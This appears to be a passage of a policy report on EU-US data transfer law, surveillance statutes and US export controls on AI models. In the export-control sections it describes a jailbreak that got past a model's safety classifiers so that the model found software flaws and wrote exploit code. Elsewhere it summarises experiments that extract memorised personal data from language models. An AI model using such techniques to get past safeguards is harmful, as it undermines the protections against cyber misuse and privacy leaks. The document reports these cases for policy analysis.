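- Bulk collection needs prior authorisation, and the General Court misread Schrems II, the French cases and *Big Brother Watch* when it decided otherwise.
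- The president's power to update the objectives of bulk collection in secret conflicts with a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Russia.

Latombe's appeal does not include the arguments about automated decisions and data security. He is asking the Court of Justice to annul the deal or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court.

The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when Duball (2026) reported on it in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, estimated in *Latombe v. European Commission* (2025) that an appeal would take at least 18 months, so a ruling before May 2027 would be a surprise.

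Latombe could lose without the Court of Justice discussing the deal. Speakers at a Cross-Border Data Forum discussion noted that the judges must examine jurisdiction even if neither side raises it, and Nash sees a reasonable chance they will find that Latombe had no right to sue. Before the judgment, one of the court's advocates general may publish a non-binding opinion. The judges usually follow such opinions, but one speaker warned that in data transfer cases they have sometimes done the opposite.

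Even a full ruling for the Commission might not settle whether the deal is lawful now. An appeal deals with errors of law in the lower court's judgment, so the Court of Justice would probably also assess the deal only as it stood in July 2023. Another case would be needed to address the changes in Washington since then.

### The oversight board loses its Democrats

Early in his second term, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Two of them sued. Clifford Chance reports that a federal district court ordered their reinstatement on 21 May 2025, ruling that a president's power to dismiss members at will was incompatible with the board's oversight role. On 1 July an appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case.

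Sources disagree about whether the board had a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make decisions. Lewis Silkin wrote in September 2025 that it had one again, but Nash wrote two months later that it did not. The short-lived reinstatement may explain the difference. If Nash is right, the board probably could not open new investigations.

The board's lack of a quorum affects the deal because the General Court relied on the board's independence when it approved the way the Attorney General appoints the review court's judges. The court also counted the board among the bodies that oversee bulk collection. The Attorney General now has no functioning board to consult about new judges, and nobody outside the agencies and the Justice Department makes the regular checks on the complaints procedure that the order provides for. The wording of the executive order and the Commission's decision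 has not changed.

### Section 702 has lapsed, but collection continues

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress passed two short extensions in the spring but failed to agree on a renewal. Collection continues under the surveillance court's latest yearly approval, which dates from March. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, a briefing by an American legal advocacy group, used this to rebut warnings that the programme would "go dark". The group gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection.

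Communications companies would probably lose if they stopped cooperating and argued that the government could no longer compel them, a possibility The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the transition rules preserve the government's existing instructions to companies and the companies' protection from customer lawsuits. The surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. The same court ruled in 2008 that instructions issued under an earlier surveillance law remained binding after that law expired.

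In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act quickly because he expects the incoming Democratic majority to insist on a very different law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose a renewal without major reforms. The matter was still unresolved on 20 November.

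The reform they most want would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but it would do nothing for Europeans. In *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the anoni.net community notes that agencies could still search for a foreigner's data without one. The article also cites an official estimate of 349,823 foreign targets in 2025.

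Europeans might gain most if Congress did nothing. Once the current approval expires, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target of this surveillance, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would answer one of the main complaints in Schrems II.

But the agencies would look for other ways to get the information. In June, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to identify other methods and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. More collection might then happen without any judge's approval, as it already does under Executive Order 12333. That could be worse for Europeans than Section 702. The limits in Executive Order 14086 would matter even more, and the president could change those too.

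### Trump v. Slaughter

The most direct threat to the deal comes from a US Supreme Court ruling. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the only grounds the statute allowed. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the dismissal, and the commission lost its protected independence.

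Schrems's group reacted the same day. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the ruling makes the "entire structure" of the deal collapse. The argument goes as follows:

1. The EU's treaties and Article 8(3) of the Charter require an independent authority to oversee data protection.
2. A foreign country must offer essentially equivalent protection, so it needs an independent authority as well.
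3. For the United States, the Commission named the Federal Trade Commission, and its decision refers to that agency 259 times.
4. The agency is no longer independent, so the Commission's finding has lost its basis.

The group extends the argument to the review court. It reads *Trump v. Slaughter* as giving the president control over all executive bodies, and the review court is one of them. Schrems therefore called on the Commission to withdraw its decision in an orderly way.

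"Collapse" overstates the legal position, because an adequacy decision stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. But EU regulators also saw a problem, and in July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the deal. The Board's chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the Commission's decision expressly mentions the Federal Trade Commission's independence and the limits on the president's power to remove its members.

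Officials from both sides replied at a privacy conference in November 2026, which Duball covered. Alex Greenstein, who runs the programme at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical impact from the ruling. He argued that the Federal Trade Commission could still enforce companies' promises and was still obliged to. Few complaints reach the agency, because a European must first try the company, then an independent dispute body and then binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling was "chiefly related to the commercial side" of the deal, not to government access to data, and that it left standard contractual clauses untouched because other institutions enforce them. The European Commission's assessment was still under way.

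Klingvall's distinction is somewhat persuasive. Both earlier deals failed in court because of what American intelligence agencies could do with the data, and the Federal Trade Commission has no role in that. *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't bring back either of the faults that made Privacy Shield invalid.

But an adequacy decision has to cover the commercial side too. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the foreign country has effective, independent supervisory authorities, even if its intelligence agencies act properly. The judges struck down all of Safe Harbor without examining every part, so if the commercial half of the new deal fails, the other half may well fail too.

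Greenstein's reply is weaker on this point. He showed that the Federal Trade Commission keeps its powers, but the objection is that the president can now dismiss anyone who uses them in a way he dislikes. That could matter even if no president ever interferes in a European privacy case, because in Schrems II the court counted the ombudsperson's lack of protection against dismissal as a flaw without any evidence of interference.

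The argument is less certain when Schrems extends it to the review court. Congress had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by statute, and the Supreme Court held that it could not. The executive branch itself wrote the rules that protect the review court's judges, so a ruling against limits imposed by Congress does not automatically cancel them, though they remain as easy to repeal as before. The dismissed members of the oversight board probably have a harder case now that even an express statutory protection has failed.

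### Who could end the deal, and when?

Schrems announced in July 2026 that he would bring another case. His lawyers were drafting it in August but had not filed it by 19 November. If it reaches the EU Court of Justice through a regulator or a national court, as his earlier cases did, the judges can consider everything that has happened since 2023. Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, advised European companies to start thinking about alternatives to American clouds.

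| Who would act | Could they consider changes since July 2023? | State of play in November 2026 | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice, in Latombe's appeal | Probably not | Pending | Not before about May 2027 |
| Court of Justice, in a new case from Schrems | Yes | Not yet filed | Around 2029 to 2031, if he files in early 2027 and the earlier cases are a guide |
| European Commission, by suspending or repealing its decision | Yes, and it has a duty to monitor them | Assessment under way | Whenever it chooses |
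| US president, by revoking Executive Order 14086 | Does not apply | Order still in force | At any time |

The Commission has little incentive to revoke the deal on its own initiative. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, up from about 2,800 a year earlier, and Klingvall promised to keep defending the deal in court. The Commission was just as reluctant to revoke Safe Harbor in 2013.

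Nash thinks it unlikely that a president would revoke the executive order, because doing so would raise costs for American companies. If a president did revoke it, the Commission's decision would remain valid and companies could lawfully keep sending data under it, even though the review court and the limits on surveillance would no longer exist. Europeans would then have to wait for the Commission to act or for another case to reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

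## Could the argument that ended the data deals be used against an AI arrangement?

The argument could be used against an AI arrangement, but only against the parts that move personal data out of the EU. It applies almost perfectly to prompts sent to an American model and fairly well to customer records at data centres. It is much weaker against transfers of model weights and barely applies to evaluation results. A successful challenge would end only the permission to send data, so any export rule or promise about AI would survive.

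### The argument in four premises

Schrems's case against the data deals comes down to four premises:

1. An EU act authorises a transfer to a foreign country.
2. The transfer affects rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
3. The foreign country's law does not give those rights essentially equivalent protection.
4. Someone has standing, meaning the right to bring the case.

If all four conditions hold, the Court of Justice can declare the EU act invalid. Schrems II fits this pattern exactly, while Schrems I fits it more loosely because the judges did not rule on American law itself. If no EU act authorises the transfer, the court has nothing to invalidate, although a national regulator can still stop a company from sending personal data abroad.

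| What moves from the EU to the US | Does an EU act authorise it? | Does it affect Charter rights? | Does US law protect it too weakly? | Can someone sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if the recipient has joined the Data Privacy Framework | Usually | Disputed | Yes: users, and people whom the prompts describe |
| Model weights | Only if they contain personal data | Only if they contain personal data | Disputed | Perhaps someone whose details the model reproduces |
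| Customer identity checks and usage logs | Yes, for data about individuals | Yes, for data about individuals | Disputed | Yes: customers and their staff |
| Evaluation results | Normally not | Rarely | Rarely matters | Probably nobody |

### Prompts

A prompt is whatever a user sends to a model. It may be a medical question, a letter about a colleague or a whole customer file, so it can easily be as private as anything on Facebook.

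The GDPR's transfer rules apply only if someone in Europe sends the data abroad. The sender could be an employer that subscribes to an American model, or the model company's own European subsidiary, as Facebook Ireland was in the Schrems cases. People who deal directly with a company in the United States are in a weaker position, because the European Data Protection Board does not count data they send abroad themselves as a transfer.

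The main dispute is whether American law still protects personal data adequately. When the General Court rejected Latombe's case, it found that the protection was adequate as of July 2023, but Schrems's group argues that this is no longer true. Prompts raise the same surveillance questions as emails. American law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of writing, images or data over a network, so a prompt probably counts even though a machine answers it. If a model company stores its users' conversations, an agency could ask for everything in a particular account, as it can with an email provider.

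A ruling against the Data Privacy Framework would not ban Europeans from using American models. Model companies could try standard contractual clauses, or serve their European customers from data centres in Europe.

### Do model weights contain personal data?

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A file of model weights contains no readable names or addresses, but the model may be able to reproduce some from its training text. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that personal data keeps its legal status even if it was already public. If such details remain in the weights, a European company would need a legal basis for sending the weights to the United States, as it would for a customer database.

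*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether Pythia models, whose training data is public, would reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from that data. Each model received the text that came just before each item. The largest model tested continued with the exact details in 13.6% of cases and the smallest in 2.7%. The largest reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but less than 5% of the phone numbers.

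This test requires a piece of the original text, but an attacker can sometimes extract training data without one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an older model whose training data included emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email header, and its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from those emails across three runs.

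In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. They tested models in 32 languages and found that most apparent leaks came from hints in the prompt. For instance, a model can guess an email address from a person's name and employer, or a phone number from a fax number that differs by one digit. The largest model they tested reproduced about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers, and the rate fell to almost zero when they excluded prompts with strong hints. The models also produced very few real email addresses or phone numbers when simply asked to list them.

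Luo and colleagues show that high leak rates can be misleading, but their explanation does not fit the Enron result, because an empty header contains no hint about whose address should follow. The training data may explain the difference, since models memorise text more readily when it appears many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that two of Meta's large Llama models appear to have memorised some entire books. But a popular book probably appears in the training data far more often than a private person's phone number. All these experiments used models with open weights, so they are only indirect evidence about the leading closed models.

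### What the regulators think

The Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it is not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. National regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

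- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail automatically, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had taken the opposite view a few months earlier. A language model breaks text into fragments, called tokens, and learns how likely they are to follow one another. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the paper argues that none of these fragments relates to a person. The Commissioner accepts that attackers have made models reproduce training data, but doubts that this matters legally, because such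 attacks take expertise, may be illegal, and require the training data to check whether the details are real. The Danish regulator also thinks that a model as such contains no personal data.

The Board's view is more convincing. The Enron experiment needed only an empty header, which anyone can type, and an attacker can often check an email address without seeing the training data. Hamburg's argument about effort is especially weak for a transfer of weights, because the recipient can query the model without limit and without a chatbot company's filters. But the Board lets a developer prove that a particular model is anonymous, so its opinion does not make all weights personal data.

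A German copyright case also weakens Hamburg's technical argument. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated the memorisation of song lyrics in a model as copying. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, regardless of how the memorisation worked in detail. Although copyright law and the GDPR set different legal tests, it would be odd if a model could contain song lyrics but not personal data such as an address.

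### Which way the weights travel

Even if weights are personal data, the argument covers few of the transfers that governments care about. The GDPR's transfer rules apply only to data leaving the EU, and the strongest closed models are mostly American, so their weights would usually travel from the United States to Europe.

The rules could apply to a European developer that copies its model to an American data centre, or to an American company that trains a model further on European customers' records and then transfers the new weights to the United States. The second transfer would be easier to challenge, because those records may be confidential and the company would know whose they were. Publishing weights on the internet is harder to classify. In 2003 the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist*, a Swedish case, that putting personal data on a web page hosted in the EU was not in itself a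 transfer abroad.

The claimant might also have trouble proving that their data is involved. Schrems knew that Facebook held his data, but someone who objects to a transfer of weights would probably have to show that the model can reproduce their details. A campaign group could test for this more easily on an open-weight model than on a closed one.

European law can also affect incoming weights if the model contains personal data. The EDPB expects a European company that uses such a model to check whether the developer broke the law in training it. A regulator could therefore act against the use of an American model in Europe, regardless of the adequacy of American law.

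### Customer checks and usage logs

Governments that want to keep advanced chips from certain users need to know who rents them. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 makes that need more pressing. A data centre might have to record its customers' owners, check identity documents and log who used which chips and when.

The GDPR protects a company's directors, owners and employees, but not information about the company as such. Usage logs also contain account names and IP addresses. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor.

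A European data centre could replace names with codes, a step called pseudonymisation, before sending logs to the United States. The leading case on this, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Board had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

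On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). That depends on whether the recipient can identify the people behind the codes. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer when it collected their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

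This could help with logs that show only how much computing power each account used. It would not help much with identity checks, because their purpose is to find out who the customer is. It would also help little with model weights, since a full name or email address identifies someone without any code.

The Charter would also apply to any international agreement the EU made to exchange these records. In July 2017 the Court of Justice advised that the EU could not conclude a planned agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada, because parts of it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Canada wanted the data to fight terrorism and serious crime. The European Parliament had asked for the court's opinion before the agreement took effect, so no individual had to complain first. An agreement to share the identities of compute customers could face the same review.

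### Evaluation results

Safety evaluations mostly produce scores, descriptions of methods and lists of weaknesses, none of which is normally personal data. No EU act needs to authorise sending them to the United States, so the court would have nothing to annul. A developer might object that a regulator had revealed its business secrets, but that dispute would be about confidentiality, not whether American law protects privacy.

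A test can involve personal data if it uses real users' conversations or prompts a model until it reveals someone's address. Evaluators can usually remove such details before sharing the results, and leaving out a few transcripts would not end the cooperation.

### Could the EU narrow the definition of personal data?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that under one amendment, data would not necessarily have been personal even if it could be used to identify someone. This might have exempted coded logs and some model weights from the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the amendment.

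The member states rejected the change too. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the position would clarify what pseudonymisation means and when a person is identifiable. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the law had not changed.

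Another part of the package would make it easier to use personal data for AI. noyb calls this "digital expropriation" because it would presume that AI companies have a legitimate interest in using the data without consent. A paper by the Council of the EU presidency suggested a narrower exception for sensitive data, such as health records, covering only cases where such data gets into an AI system or model incidentally.

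Neither change alone would permit transfers to the United States, because the GDPR requires a company to have one legal basis for using data and another for sending it abroad. The Court of Justice could also read the Charter's right to data protection more broadly than a narrowed GDPR, since EU legislators cannot amend the Charter by ordinary law.

### Section 702 and the owners of data centres

Whether American law protects data well enough depends partly on whom the intelligence agencies can compel to cooperate. Section 702 applies to any "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, the term included communication providers with access to messages in transit or in storage, according to wording quoted by the law firm ZwillGen.

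One company challenged an order by arguing that it was not such a provider, and the surveillance court agreed. The company's identity is secret. The Brennan Center cites a New York Times report that the ruling concerned data centres for cloud computing.

Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exemptions for hotels, libraries, restaurants and a few other places. The Brennan Center says the government proposed such broad wording to hide the kind of company it had in mind. EFF, an American digital rights group, thinks the definition could cover landlords and maintenance workers.

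The definition can now include a company that owns a data centre but doesn't run the services inside it, which is the important change for AI. Such a company may never handle a customer's prompts, but it has access to the machines that receive and store them. The older definition probably already covered the model company, because it included companies that offer remote storage or processing to the public.

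Supporters of the law promised that it would be used narrowly. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), Congress intended to cover only the type of company in the court case, and the government planned to approach very few of them. The Justice Department made a similar commitment. These promises may reassure small businesses with wifi, such as barber shops, but they don't help AI users if press reports are right that the type of company in question is cloud data centres. In Schrems II, the EU court gave little weight to a similar promise.

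Although Section 702 has lapsed, the wider definition could return if Congress renews the law unchanged. A Senate bill would extend Section 702 for four years but repeal the wider definition.

The law has no general exception for data stored outside the United States. It is less clear how far the law compels an American company to hand over data from a European data centre, and the surveillance court does most of its work in secret.

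### The CLOUD Act and data stored in Europe

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is much clearer about location. It grew out of a dispute over American prosecutors' warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the act while the case was before the Supreme Court. Under the act, a provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

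The act applies to communication services and to "remote computing services", which American law defines as storage or processing offered to the public over a network. Rented compute fits that definition well. An order could cover prompts, a model's answers, customer records and probably the weights that a European developer keeps with an American cloud company. But it could only make the company hand over data, and would not give the American government a right to use the chips or switch them off.

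The CLOUD Act is less vulnerable than Section 702 to the arguments in Schrems II. It serves criminal investigations, and prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant based on probable cause to obtain the content of messages, though they can get basic customer records more easily. Agencies using Section 702 don't need such a warrant to obtain content.

European and American rules on which law takes priority may still conflict. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though a company may have another legal ground for the transfer. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American court to cancel some orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an executive agreement with the United States under the act, as Britain and Australia do. The EU opened talks in 2019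 but had not concluded an agreement by 2025.

Putting a data centre in Frankfurt therefore does not by itself put its data beyond American legal reach. If a European subsidiary of an American company runs the centre, an American court would ask whether the parent company controls the data. An independent European company that merely buys American software or chips is safer, as long as its supplier cannot access the data.

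### A hospital loses the Data Privacy Framework

Suppose a German hospital uses an American company's model to summarise patient records. The model runs in a Frankfurt data centre owned by an American cloud company, and the patient records stay there. But the model company's staff in the United States can open the model's logs to fix faults and look for misuse, and the hospital's billing details also go to the United States. Both American companies have joined the Data Privacy Framework, and then the Court of Justice annuls it.

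| Link | After the annulment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends patient records to Frankfurt | Stands | The data stays in the EU, so the hospital does not need an adequacy decision |
| The model runs in Frankfurt | Stands | American export law governs the arrival of its weights, and the GDPR's transfer rules do not |
| Staff in the United States open logs with patient data | Fails unless the companies find another legal basis | Giving a company in the United States access to data counts as a transfer, even if the data stays on a European server |
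| Names and billing details of hospital staff go to the United States | Loses its basis, but contractual clauses may replace it | Intelligence agencies are less likely to want this data |
| American authorities order a company to hand over patient data | Unchanged | Their power comes from American law and never depended on the framework |

So the hospital could keep using the model the next day. It would have to stop the American staff from opening its logs, or have the companies move that work to Europe. This would be inconvenient, especially if only a few engineers in California understood a fault, but it would not require new chips or weights.

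Standard contractual clauses might restore the access, depending on why the court annulled the framework. If the judges objected only to the Federal Trade Commission's loss of independence, the clauses could probably still work, because they don't rely on that agency. If the judges found that American surveillance law gave patients too little protection, the clauses would have the same weakness.

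The harder question is whether the hospital may keep an American-owned supplier at all. The GDPR allows it to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and the annulment would strengthen the case that an American company cannot offer them. France's highest administrative court heard a similar case in October 2020, when opponents tried to stop Microsoft from hosting a national health database in the Netherlands. The judge accepted that the United States might demand the data, but refused to suspend the project and asked for stronger safeguards.

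In March 2021 the same court allowed the medical booking service Doctolib to store vaccination appointments with Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary. The court relied on several protections, including encryption with a key held by a separate company in France, so Amazon could not read the appointments.

A hospital that uses an AI model cannot rely on encryption alone, because a chip normally has to decrypt a patient's record before the model can summarise it. Some newer chips can process data in a protected area that the data centre's owner cannot read. This would make it harder for the owner to obey an American order for the data, but the hospital would have to trust the chip's maker and check that readable copies did not end up in the logs.

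The supplier also cannot promise that an order will never come. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

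## What have governments done to restrict the export of models and weights?

The United States has restricted exports of AI models in two ways, and China has drafted controls. A January 2025 US rule covered model weights and largely exempted close allies, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, that made no exception for allies. Anthropic responded by switching off two of the world's strongest models for everyone.

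### The weights rule that nobody had to obey

Category 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can add it up before anyone has tested the model. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, describes the threshold as adjustable, so officials could have raised it as ordinary models grew.

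The category left out weights that anyone can download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send secret weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world. The exemption makes sense for models that are already public, because a licence does nothing about copies in circulation, but less sense for a powerful unpublished model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still be useful here, but only at the right chokepoints.

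If a foreign developer trained a large closed model on advanced chips covered by American export law, the rule also applied that law to the model's weights, even if someone later fine-tuned or compressed the model. A cloud company that helped train such a model for a customer from outside the group of close allies was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

That group had eighteen members besides the United States, including Britain, Japan, France and Germany. Under the rule's security conditions, a company headquartered in one of them could receive controlled weights without a licence, even in a third country, unless that country was Macau or under a US arms embargo. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the group, so a Polish or Austrian company did not qualify. But any company could check in advance whether it qualified.

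BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule, gave exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025, and a year to meet the security standards for storing weights. Two days before the first deadline, the department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". No exporter had to follow the weights controls, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Their formal deletion took effect on 19 November 2026, five months after the department imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic.

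### A letter on a Friday evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software.

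Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Senior officials then held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites reports that the officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners, and gave it about ninety minutes. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company had failed.

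The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without publishing a rule. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China. In this one, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

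The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to them as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign national excludes permanent residents. An engineer with a green card could therefore keep working on the models at Anthropic, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

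Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed online.

Lutnick did not use the category for weights, although it was still in the regulations. It would have fit poorly because Anthropic kept the weights and its foreign customers only sent prompts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is novel to treat both a model and access to it as subject to export law. Lawyers dispute whether the law allows this, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued.

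### Was the danger real?

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited powers meant to keep civilian technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but did not describe how those services might use these models. Officials explained the restrictions to the press by citing the Amazon finding. They feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards, and use its hacking abilities.

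How serious a jailbreak is depends on what it unlocks. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. It sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some routine security work, so a user who gets past them may get help only with requests of that kind. The most serious kind of jailbreak, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in the mildest group because it got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

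Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5.

The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took a similar view in an open letter quoted by Bracy, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. The government's side is harder to assess because it never published its evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that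 the administration complained Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this technique, but that does not prove that Fable 5 was safe. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it had given Mythos 5 to so few organisations because of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. A government alarmed by those abilities could also treat Anthropic's comparison with other models as a reason to restrict those models too.

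### How Anthropic got its models back

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

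He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the promises that Anthropic had made in return, based on a letter seen by Reuters:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for others to report them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
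- It would report malicious activity to the government.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American institutions |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | American institutions first, while Anthropic discussed access for others with the government |

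To fix the original problem, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Beyond this fix, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced future models, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick warned that he could bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement resembled a conditional licence, but no published rule set out what a company had to do to keep it.

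The government continued to influence access to models after the formal controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still consulting officials about which other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have Mythos 5. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, under a voluntary approach that President Trump had set out in an executive order on 2 June. Under the order, developers can offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Such a request was probably harder to refuse after the Anthropic letter.

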